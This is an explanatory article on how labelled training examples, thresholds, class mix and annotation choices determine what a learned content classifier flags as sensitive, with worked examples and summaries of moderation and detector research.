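# How training examples define what a learned content classifier treats as sensitive

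## What is a learned content classifier, and what are its training examples?

A content classifier is a program that assigns a text, an image or a conversation to a category, such as "sensitive" or "not sensitive". A learned content classifier is built from examples instead of a written rule. Its builders collect the examples, give each one a category, called its *label*, and run a training procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels on most of the examples. The model can then classify any new input. The person or model that attaches the labels is an *annotator*. Examples labeled with the category the builders want to find are *positive examples*, and those with the opposite label are *negative examples*.

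Organisations that use classifiers usually also have a *stated policy*, a written description of what the classifier should flag. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words of moderation policy for the social network Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. A trained classifier does not contain this text and learns only as much of the policy as its labelled examples reflect.

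### Where content classifiers work

Social platforms are the most familiar setting for content classifiers. On Bluesky, software from Hive applies six of the nine main warning labels, including "nudity" and "self-harm", while human moderators apply "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". Chatbot companies run classifiers on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out conversations about subjects such as biology and self-harm for a slower model to review. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that first screens exchanges with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a larger model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while it processes text). The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

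A third use is filtering a language model's training text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could also help someone build a weapon, so that the models would not acquire that knowledge.

States use classifiers too. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, reports that WeChat, Weibo and Douyin scan posts automatically for politically sensitive content and leave ambiguous cases to human reviewers. Law also notes that the more harshly a state represses dissent, the fewer examples of dissent its engineers have for training, because people who fear punishment keep quiet or write in code.

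The word "sensitive" means different things in different systems. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to conflictual language, profanity, sexually explicit material, drugs, self-harm and spam. For a Chinese censor it means politically unwelcome, and China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes a leaked dataset with 38 categories for news articles. OpenAI's moderation service for software developers has 13 categories, none for politics, profanity or spam. O'Brien and colleagues' list of suspect terms includes "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that ordinary biology laboratories use every day.

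Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that research datasets define hate, abuse and toxicity differently, and that the same expression can draw different decisions under different rules. To know what a "sensitive content" classifier flags, one therefore has to know whose examples its builders used.

### Three ways to build a filter

Suppose a platform wants to filter posts about drugs and receives three documents. The first is a dealer's advertisement with prices and a phone number. The second is a newspaper report on the dealer's trial, which quotes the advertisement. The third is a pharmacy leaflet for codeine, an opioid painkiller.

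The simplest filter is a list of suspect words, written by staff, and software that flags every text containing one of them. Chinese platforms generally automate censorship this way, according to ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship*. Anyone who holds the list knows exactly what the filter flags, but single words don't reliably show what a text means. The newspaper report contains every word of the advertisement it quotes, and the leaflet contains "codeine", so a drugs list may well flag all three documents. When Antypas and colleagues gathered tweets by keyword, they dropped "snow", a slang word for cocaine, because most tweets that contain it have nothing to do with cocaine.

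O'Brien and colleagues tested such a list on scientific papers. It had 6,178 terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. It caught 98% of the documents they wanted to remove, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were ones they wanted to remove. Hash lists work similarly, comparing a file with digital fingerprints of files already banned. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe both methods as efficient against known violations but weak against nuance, new contexts and small alterations.

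The second way is to train a model on labelled examples. The platform collects advertisements, which it labels positive, and news reports, leaflets and unrelated posts, which it labels negative. The reports and leaflets are *near-miss negatives*. They resemble the positives in most respects, especially vocabulary, so a model that responded only to drug words would misclassify them during training. According to OpenAI's announcement, the classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It learns an approximation of the policy from what the positive examples have in common and how they differ from the negative ones. If the platform changes its policy on codeine leaflets, it has to change the labels and retrain the model.

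The remaining way is to give a general language model the written policy with each document and ask for a verdict. Changing the policy then only requires editing its text, but each decision takes more time and computing power. Examples still have a role in this method. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including four to six short labelled ones in the policy.

Builders often combine methods. In O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter, a keyword list flagged documents and a trained classifier examined only those, which made up less than 10% of the text.

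### From example to action

The trained kind of filter is the subject here, and it works in a sequence of steps that can each change the result.

Building a classifier begins with collecting examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents, 67,517 positive and 130,667 negative. The positives were mainly research papers on topics such as dual-use virology, along with versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The rewritten versions were added because a classifier trained only on scientific papers might fail on other kinds of text. The negatives included ordinary web pages and general biology papers, which resemble the positives. Commercial systems use a similar mixture. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists real-world data with identifying details removed, *active learning* (in which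 a model helps choose the examples most worth labelling), expert annotation, and synthetic text.

An annotator then labels each example, in the simplest case with a 1 or a 0. A 1 on the dealer's advertisement does not record whether the annotator objected to the prices, the phone number or the word "cocaine", so the training procedure can rely only on the pattern across many examples.

Next the model converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes a moderation classifier that Markov, Zhang and colleagues built at OpenAI. In that classifier, a small final component called a classification head turns the embedding into a score for each category. Training adjusts the model's numerical settings so that positive examples tend to score high and negative ones low.

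The classifier gives a new input a score, usually between 0 and 1, that represents the model's confidence that the input belongs to the category, not how harmful it is. OpenAI's documentation for its moderation service shows a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. The high score is correct because the category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, whether or not anyone would want to remove the film.

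To turn the score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the system flags an input. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of an email with a spam score of 0.75, which goes to the spam folder under one threshold and to the inbox under another. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, has a threshold of 0.5, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, which removed about 5% of one of their datasets. At that threshold, a document that scores 0.02 is removed even though the model rates it as very probably harmless. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, a preference that the labels don't contain.

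The last step is to act on the classifier's output. OpenAI's documentation suggests filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer, or intervening with the account that posted it. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, large platforms often use the score to choose among these actions, acting automatically on some content and sending the rest to human reviewers.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two directions. A *false positive* is an input that it flags although the input does not belong to the category, such as the newspaper report. A *false negative* is an input that belongs to the category and gets through. Suppose the drugs filter processes 1,000 posts, of which 30 really are drug advertisements, with these invented results:

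| | Drug advertisement | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 (true positives) | 16 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 6 (false negatives) | 954 (true negatives) |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are true cases, here 24 / (24 + 16) = 0.60. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the filter flags, here 24 / (24 + 6) = 0.80. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.80 / (0.60 + 0.80), or about 0.69. When precision and recall are far apart, F1 stays close to the lower one, according to Google's machine learning course, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

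Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this filter. It classifies 97.8% of the posts correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would reach 97.0%. The problem is worse for rarer categories. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04% of a sample of user prompts, so a self-harm classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.96% accurate on that sample.

Raising the threshold tends to remove false positives and add false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Bluesky's deployed system shows one extreme. On 1,000 random posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22. Everything it flagged was a violation, and it missed nearly nine violations in ten. (The sample held only about 27 violating posts, so the recall figure is rough.)

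These numbers also depend on the test set. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had a precision of 58% on scientific papers, but the same list had a precision of 44% after they added web pages to the test set. Someone must also sort the test items into the two columns before anyone can fill in such a table. For the Bluesky posts, two of the researchers labelled each post independently and a third settled disagreements. A precision of 1.00 means that the researchers had also labelled as violations all the posts that the system flagged.

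### Stated policy, labels and effective target

The drugs example shows how the stated policy, the labels, and the *effective target* (what the trained classifier actually flags) can differ.

Antypas and colleagues define their drugs category as content that "encourages, promotes or glorifies the use of regulated drugs", and extend it to content that mentions selling, buying or trying to obtain them. The dealer's advertisement clearly qualifies. The newspaper report mentions sales without promoting drugs, so someone reading the definition literally would include it, but someone considering the rule's purpose probably would not. The codeine leaflet is a doubtful case if it tells patients how to renew a prescription. OpenAI's nearest category, "illicit", covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, so it arguably excludes an advertisement that only lists prices.

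Annotators have to settle such cases because each example needs a label, and they may do so inconsistently. Markov and colleagues found that annotators given imprecise instructions have to rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting labels confuse the model. Even if the platform's annotators agree and label all reports and leaflets negative, the classifier may still flag leaflets. This could happen if the training set held thousands of advertisements and only a handful of leaflets, which share much of the advertisements' vocabulary. The effective target would then differ from what the platform wanted, even though the labels were correct.

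At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues similarly found that earlier versions of their classifier rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence, even though their policy on hateful content explicitly exempted neutral statements that refer to a group's identity. They attributed this to bias in the training data and added new examples to reduce it.

The threshold also affects which documents a classifier flags. The same trained model flags many more documents at a threshold of 0.0105 than at 0.5, even when the policy and labels stay the same. A new version of the model can have a comparable effect, and OpenAI warns developers that they may need to recalibrate rules based on its scores as it upgrades the service.

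An outsider can find it hard to tell which gap they are looking at. Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled and judged 83.7% of them to be violations. They then examined the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar in meaning and judged 34.6% of them to be violations. Bluesky's system appears to flag some content its policy permits and miss a good deal that its policy forbids. But Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so part of the difference may arise because the researchers and Bluesky interpret the policy differently.

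Testing a classifier on fresh labelled examples can reveal where it departs from its labels, provided that the test includes the right cases. A test set with no pharmacy leaflets, for example, will not show that the classifier flags them. Testing is less likely to reveal where the labels themselves depart from the policy. If the same annotators labelled the test set, precision and recall can both be excellent even though the classifier applies a standard that differs from the policy.

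## How does training turn labelled examples into a boundary?

A learned classifier computes its score using a formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights to make the scores fit the labels. Modern classifiers have millions or billions of weights, but the same principle applies to a formula with two weights and a constant, which is small enough to work through by hand.

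### Fitting weights to labels

Suppose a platform wants to flag instructions for making illegal drugs, and describes every post by two features. Feature x₁ is 1 if the post mentions drugs and 0 if it doesn't. Feature x₂ is 1 if the post gives instructions of any kind and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two features and b is a constant that shifts every score by the same amount. The classifier flags a post when z is above 0. Posts with a z of exactly 0 lie on the *decision boundary*, which with two features is a straight line.

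The *logistic function* converts z, which can be any number, into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A z of 0 gives a p of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88. To measure how badly the current weights fit the labels, the training procedure computes a *logistic loss* for each example i:

Lᵢ = −[tᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Here tᵢ is the label (1 for a positive example, 0 for a negative one), pᵢ is the classifier's probability for that example, and ln is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for each example, because the other is multiplied by zero. The total loss L is the sum over all examples. A positive example adds 0.13 to L if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.88, and 2.13 if the probability is 0.12, so confident mistakes add the most. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2023) describe the same goal as choosing the weights that maximise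 the log probability of the true labels.

*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it changes every weight in the direction that reduces L:

wⱼ ← wⱼ − η Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ) xᵢⱼ  and  b ← b − η Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ)

Here η is the step size, xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in example i, and Σᵢ sums over the examples. The difference pᵢ − tᵢ is the classifier's error on example i. Each example therefore contributes to the change in the weights of the features it contains, and it contributes more when the error is larger.

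In a small example, the training set has one positive, a post with instructions for making a drug, at (1,1), and one negative, a post about the weather, at (0,0). Training starts with w₁, w₂ and b at 0, so every probability is 0.5, and η is 1. After one step both weights are 0.5 and b is still 0. The weights are equal because the positive example has both features and the negative has neither. If training starts again with a second negative, a newspaper report on a dealer's trial, at (1,0), the positive example raises w₁ by 0.5 and the report lowers it by 0.5. After the first step w₁ is 0, w₂ is 0.5 and b is −0.5, so at this point mentioning drugs does not affect the classifier's output.

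### The maximum-margin rule

Many lines can separate the same positive and negative examples. The *maximum-margin rule* picks the one that leaves the widest gap on either side. In symbols, it chooses w₁, w₂ and b to

minimise ½(w₁² + w₂²), subject to yᵢ(w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

where yᵢ is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The condition forces every positive to score at least 1 and every negative to score at most −1. The choice of 1 is a convention. Doubling w₁, w₂ and b doubles every score without moving the boundary, so something has to fix the scale. The distance between the line where z is 1 and the line where z is −1 equals 2/√(w₁² + w₂²), which is why the smallest weights give the widest gap.

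Logistic loss and maximum margin look like different recipes, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that they lead to the same place when a linear boundary can separate the examples perfectly. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction converges to the maximum-margin one. The convergence is very slow, so a real training run usually stops somewhere short of it. (The proof covers formulas without a separate b. One can treat b as the weight of a feature that always equals 1, and in the drugs example this leaves all the answers below unchanged.)

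Real labels often contradict each other, so no line satisfies every condition. Minimizing the logistic loss still gives a best compromise, and a softer version of the maximum-margin rule lets some examples break the condition but penalizes each violation.

### One positive example, three categories

The maximum-margin rule makes it possible to see exactly how each new example redefines the drugs category.

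With only the drug instructions at (1,1) and the weather post at (0,0), the conditions are w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1 and b ≤ −1. Together they require w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are w = (1,1), with b = −1. The newspaper report at (1,0) scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, which puts it on the boundary, because the labels don't show whether drugs or instructions made the positive example positive.

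If the platform adds the report as a negative example, the solution must also satisfy w₁ + b ≤ −1. Since w₁ + w₂ + b must still be at least 1, w₂ has to be at least 2, and w₁ can be 0. The solution is w = (0,2), b = −1. The classifier's score no longer depends on whether a post mentions drugs, and it flags any post that gives instructions. A cooking recipe at (0,1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, the same as the drug instructions.

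If the platform also adds the recipe as a negative, w₂ + b must be at most −1, and by the same reasoning w₁ must also be at least 2. The solution becomes w = (2,2), b = −3. Now only a post with both features scores above 0.

| Training examples | w | b | Weather post | News report | Recipe | Drug instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug instructions (+), weather post (−) | (1,1) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
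| The same, with the news report (−) | (0,2) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with the recipe (−) | (2,2) | −3 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The positive example and the platform's intention stayed the same throughout. Changing the negative examples moved the effective target from an undecided mixture to "instructions on any subject" and then to "drug instructions". In the middle row, every label is correct and the classifier fits all of them. It would score perfectly on a test set of weather posts, news reports and drug instructions. But it also flags recipes, which someone who read only the positive examples could not predict.

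Some examples also affect the boundary more than others. In the last row, the weather post scores −3, well beyond the required −1, so deleting it would not move the boundary. Lecture slides for Stanford's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* call the examples that fix the boundary *support vectors*. Adding ten thousand more weather posts would not move the maximum-margin line, but the single recipe moved it a long way. Researchers apply the same idea when they remove examples and retrain to measure each one's contribution.

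### Boundaries that fit the same examples

In the first row of the table, "flag drugs", "flag instructions" and "flag posts with both" all fit the two labelled examples. The maximum-margin rule produced a compromise because it keeps the weights small, and another training procedure could have produced a different boundary. By the last row the platform had labelled all four possible kinds of post, so only one way of classifying them fit the labels. But each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of kinds. Twenty features give more than a million kinds, and any realistic training set leaves most of them unlabelled.

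This freedom is called *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) defined a training procedure as underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. They argued that such models can behave very differently on other data. They illustrated this with an epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate and the length of infection. Early case counts show only how fast infections grow, and many pairs of values produce the same growth. Two pairs that fit the early data identically can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude, and the starting point of the search determines which pair it finds.

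The paper also describes 1,000 versions of a model that predicts eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All performed about equally well on British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and the British results barely predicted it (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect).

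D'Amour and colleagues showed that identically trained models often fail in different ways. Earlier research had blamed such failures on training data in which a misleading feature really does predict the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because identically trained models should then fail in the same way.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured the effect in toxicity classifiers. They made 40 *fine-tuned* versions of one language model by continuing its training on labelled examples from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit toxic speech. The training runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the classification head and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 models whose accuracy was close to that of a public classifier and ran them on four datasets. For 34% of the texts, at least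 two of the 35 models gave opposite classifications.

That figure overstates how much one unlucky seed matters, because it counts a text even if only one model disagrees with the rest. Two models picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts. Three of the four datasets were also unfamiliar and hard, and the public classifier got only 58% to 68% of their texts right. On ToxiGen's own test texts, where it got 83% right, random pairs still disagreed 6.8% of the time. Disagreement between models was higher on texts that had divided human annotators, but still substantial where the annotators were unanimous. For some posts, removal therefore depends on the random seed, and neither the policy nor the labels explain the outcome.

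Agreement between two models does not prove they learned the same rule. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on images and tabular data, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced more disagreement about individual inputs than changing the order of the data. For inputs on which the networks agreed, the researchers used several methods to estimate which features had mattered. Similarly accurate networks sometimes appeared to reach the same answer from different features. These estimates are imperfect, and none of the data was moderation text.

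A builder can estimate how many decisions are unstable without training hundreds of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that, on employment data, a small set of retrained models gave a good estimate, as long as both the training data and the training settings varied across the set.

### What the pretrained model contributes

In the drugs example, someone had already chosen the two features. A real classifier usually gets its features from the embeddings of a *pretrained model*, one already trained on a large body of general text or images. Training on the labelled examples mostly selects among distinctions the embeddings already contain.

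If the embedding doesn't capture the distinction, the classifier can't learn it from labels unless training also changes the embedding. Suppose the platform's software recorded only whether a post mentions drugs. The drug instructions and the news report would both be represented by the number 1, though one is labelled positive and the other negative. No choice of weights could separate them, however many such pairs the platform collected.

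A few labels can be enough when the pretrained model already represents the distinction. In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) trained a probe to tell AI-written text from human writing, using about 25 labelled texts of each kind and leaving the pretrained model unchanged. On text from AI systems absent from its training data, the probe scored a random AI text above a random human one 89% of the time. A detector fully fine-tuned on about 30,000 texts did so 83% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the probe. When both methods had the same data, full fine-tuning did better on four of five model designs.

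Fine-tuning on texts labelled "AI" and "human" taught the detector to separate them by how predictable they are to a language model. AI text tends to be more predictable, so this distinction fitted the labels well, but fluent, formal human prose is also predictable. The detector gave the median formal essay by a native English speaker a 99.5% probability of being AI-written, and gave AI text with unusually random word choices a median probability of only about 10%. When Smirnov raised the randomness setting of an AI system whose output the detector had been catching, 86 of 100 samples passed as human. In effect, the detector identified something closer to predictable text than to AI-written text, and much of that distinction came from the pretrained model.

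Pretrained models with similar losses can represent different distinctions. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified cities only by code names, so the models could learn the geography only from the statements themselves. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and all ended with a similar pretraining loss. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

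Accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. On new questions of the familiar kind, the median model was 89% accurate, and models that failed the mixed test did as well as those that passed it. To test whether the internal map was the cause, the researchers gave some models the cities' true coordinates. This raised accuracy on the mixed test from 17% to 90%, whereas shuffled coordinates left it at 17%.

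An artificial geography task shows that changing the pretrained model can alter how a classifier treats unfamiliar inputs, even if the labels stay the same, and that a test on familiar inputs can miss the change. It can't show how much moderation classifiers vary because of their pretrained models.

### Class mix and threshold

A classifier also learns from its training examples how common the category is. If only 1% of the examples are positive, a model that gives every input a probability of 0.01 has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.693 for one that always gives 0.5. Despite its low loss, the first model is useless as a filter because it gives every input the same score. Builders therefore often train on a much higher proportion of positives than occurs in use, which makes the classifier's scores too high.

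Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let p be the classifier's score, π the share of positives in training and π′ the share in use. The corrected probability p′ satisfies

ln(p′/(1−p′)) = ln(p/(1−p)) + ln(π′/(1−π′)) − ln(π/(1−π))

Each term is a *log-odds*, which is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. If a classifier is trained on data that is 50% positive and used on data that is 1% positive, a score of 0.90 becomes 2.20 − 4.60 − 0 = −2.40 in log-odds, or a probability of about 0.08.

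In a set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a score of 0.90 means that positives receive this score nine times as often as negatives do. Suppose 9% of positives and 1% of negatives receive it. Among 10,000 posts in deployment, 100 are positive and 9,900 are negative, so 9 positives and 99 negatives get the score. Only 8.3% of the 108 posts with this score are therefore positive.

In the drugs formula, the correction would subtract 4.60 from b and leave w₁ and w₂ unchanged. This does not change the order of the scores, so the builders can get the same effect by moving the threshold. To flag only posts that are more likely than not to be positive, they would have to set the threshold on the uncorrected score at 0.99 instead of 0.50.

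The correction rests on two assumptions. One is that the scores are *calibrated* on the training mix, meaning that 90% of the inputs that score 0.90 there are positive. Language models used as moderators often fall short of this kind of reliability in ways that accuracy doesn't show. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested ten such models on equal numbers of harmful and benign items. One flagged 85% of the benign items, and another missed 54% of the harmful ones. Hu also measured calibration and how well a model's confidence identified its likely errors, and found that the measures of reliability often disagreed.

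The other assumption is that the positives and the negatives each look the same in use as in training, and only their proportions differ. Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky study shows how this can fail. Shieldstral, a safety model given Bluesky's policy, caught 96% of the violations among random posts and 97% among posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Its precision was 0.07 on the random posts and 0.85 on the labelled ones, mostly because under 3% of the random posts were violations, against 84% of the labelled ones. But the figures also imply that the model flagged about a third of the permitted posts in the random sample and nearly nine in ten in the labelled sample. Permitted posts that Bluesky has labelled mostly come close to violating the policy, and a correction for class mix alone would not predict how often the model flags them.

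Conversely, if a builder fills the training set with near-miss negatives, most negatives in use are easier than those in training, and the formula may push the scores down too far. The safest check is a labelled sample of live traffic, although the sample has to be large for a rare category. At a rate of 1%, a thousand random posts would contain about ten positives.

Moving the threshold can change both the number of errors and who bears them. In Smirnov's study, one detector flagged 40% of formal essays at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of a reference set of human answers. A stricter threshold, which caught 90% of AI text of a familiar kind, flagged 5.5% of the essays. Catching 90% of the text from unfamiliar AI systems required a much looser threshold, which flagged 69% of formal human writing from other sources.

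### Choosing which examples to label

Examples near the boundary have the most influence on where it falls, so builders with a limited budget can use active learning to try to label those first. In a common version, annotators next label the inputs whose scores from the current model are closest to the boundary.

Choosing which examples to label, known as active learning, can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If posts are arranged along a line from harmless to harmful, with a single unknown point where the policy begins to apply, labelling the middle post rules out half of the line, and the next label can split the remaining half. Ten labels chosen this way narrow the point down to about a thousandth of the line, while ten random labels typically leave an uncertainty of around a tenth. MIT's course notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* show that, in a simple case, the error after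 n labels shrinks like 2⁻ⁿ under active learning and like 1/n under random sampling. The notes add that retraining a large model after every label is too expensive, so builders select examples in batches.

In the drugs example, the news report and the recipe both score exactly 0 after the first two labels, so an active learner would select one of them for labelling next, whereas random sampling might keep returning weather posts. But if the active learner selects the report and retrains, the recipe then scores 1, the same as the drug instructions, and no longer counts as uncertain. A learner that selects only uncertain cases would not select the recipe, and the classifier would go on flagging recipes. Practical methods therefore also try to cover different regions of the data.

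Choosing which posts to label, instead of sampling them at random, can bring only modest gains on real moderation data. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares four selection strategies with random sampling for detecting hate speech on TikTok. In one set of runs, with labels from a language model, choosing the posts the classifier was most uncertain about tied with random sampling on two of four scores and beat it by 0.008 and 0.021 on the others.

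Cases near the boundary also tend to be the hardest to label. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a system that generates images close to the edge of a safety policy, and says that such cases are rare in ordinary data and the most likely to need expensive expert judgement. A wrong label on one of them can also do more damage because it moves the boundary, whereas a wrong label on a weather post would probably be easy to spot.

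### Google's advertising-safety experiment

Google has used machine learning for years to find advertisements that break its rules. 9to5Google's *Google on how LLMs compare to ML systems for ads safety* quotes the company as saying that its older systems needed "hundreds of thousands, if not millions of examples". In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (August 2025), Krause and Chang of Google's advertising team described a method that needs a few hundred.

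Their process starts with a language model that has had no special training for the task. Given a description of the category, such as clickbait, the model labels a large collection of advertisements. Software then groups the advertisements labelled clickbait into clusters of similar items, and does the same for those labelled benign. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model probably has trouble telling the two categories apart. From each overlap, the software selects pairs of very similar advertisements with opposite labels and sends them to human experts. If there are too many pairs for the experts to review, it prioritises those that cover more of the data. The process can still miss part of the problem in the drugs example, the confident mistake about recipes, because it looks only for places where the model's own labels conflict.

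The experts' labels are split at random into two sets, one for fine-tuning the model and one for evaluating it. The fine-tuned model then labels the advertisements again, and the cycle repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or until it stops improving.

Krause and Chang did not use precision and recall, because even policy experts disagree about many advertisements and there is no undisputed right answer. They used *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

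κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect. Chance agreement can be high. Two people who each label a random 95% of advertisements benign will agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa will be 0.

The experiment covered two tasks, one easier and one harder, and two versions of Google's Gemini Nano model, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights. In the baseline condition each model trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. In the other it trained on expert labels from the selection process, about 400 to 450 for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. The kappa scores were:

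| Agreement between | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, crowd labels, and experts | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Smaller model, expert labels, and experts | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Larger model, crowd labels, and experts | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, expert labels, and experts | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 56% and 65% with less than 0.5% as many labels. The smaller model did about equally well with the large and small sets of labels, so it also needed far fewer. All four models stopped improving when their agreement with the experts was still well below the experts' agreement with one another. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

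The result is good evidence that a few hundred well-chosen expert labels can replace a very large crowd-labelled set. It is weaker evidence for active learning, because the two conditions differed in three ways: experts replaced crowd workers, whose labels agreed only moderately with the experts', the examples were selected differently, and the share of positives rose from about 5% to about 40%. Having experts label 400 random advertisements would have helped to separate these causes, although at a 5% rate only about 20 would have been positive. Krause and Chang put a good deal of weight on label quality, and write that expert agreement above 0.8 is necessary to outperform crowd labels reliably.

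The evaluation labels came from the same selection process as the expert training labels, so they also concentrate on confusing cases and are about 40% positive. The evaluation scores therefore measure agreement on difficult advertisements. Krause and Chang report that under 1% of advertisements in production are clickbait, and a model trained on the selected set would need a new threshold before its scores meant the same thing there.

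## How does an abstract category become a set of labelled examples?

Training treats the labels as correct, but a word such as "hateful" or "sensitive" does not determine which posts it covers. To decide that, the classifier's builders collect candidate posts, write a guideline, recruit and train annotators, have them label the posts, and then merge conflicting answers into one label per post. Any of these choices can change which posts the category covers, even if its name stays the same.

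*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive language and counted the choices their makers reported. Antypas and colleagues built X-Sensitive, a set of 8,000 English tweets that covers more than hate speech and can be followed through every stage of its construction.

### Choosing the candidates

Most posts are harmless, so a random sample contains few positives, and builders usually search where they expect to find more. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 73 datasets relied on keyword searches, 26 on posts sent to particular pages or communities, and 25 on posts by particular users. (Some combined these methods.)

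Antypas and colleagues started with 453 seed terms. The drug terms came from Talk to Frank, a British drugs advice service, and many of the self-harm terms came from earlier research on eating disorders and suicide. Software grouped the terms by their embeddings and added words that lay close to each group. The researchers then removed the words they considered irrelevant, leaving 3,342 keywords. A dealer's post that uses an unlisted emoji or phrase can enter a dataset collected with these keywords only if it also contains a listed word.

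The same searches also supplied the tweets labelled "not sensitive". The words most characteristic of these tweets include "depression", "triggering" and "mental", presumably because the self-harm keywords retrieved many posts about mental health that annotators then judged not sensitive. Negative examples that closely resemble sensitive posts are useful for training, but the method also makes the "not sensitive" tweets in X-Sensitive an unusual sample of Twitter. About 49% of the dataset's tweets were labelled sensitive, whereas an earlier experiment that the researchers cite put inappropriate content at 5% to 7% of what social media users see.

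Another risk of keyword searches is that the classifier learns the search terms instead of the category. Antypas and colleagues therefore arranged the data so that about half of the 2,000 test tweets shared no search keyword with the training tweets.

### Writing the guideline

Of the 135 datasets in the survey, 23 came with no definition of what annotators were looking for, and 71 used one from earlier work. Antypas and colleagues based their definition on the community guidelines of several social platforms. Their instructions define sensitive content as anything that violates such guidelines, then list the categories, which include profanity, drugs and self-harm. In the binary version of the dataset, "sensitive" means that at least one category applies.

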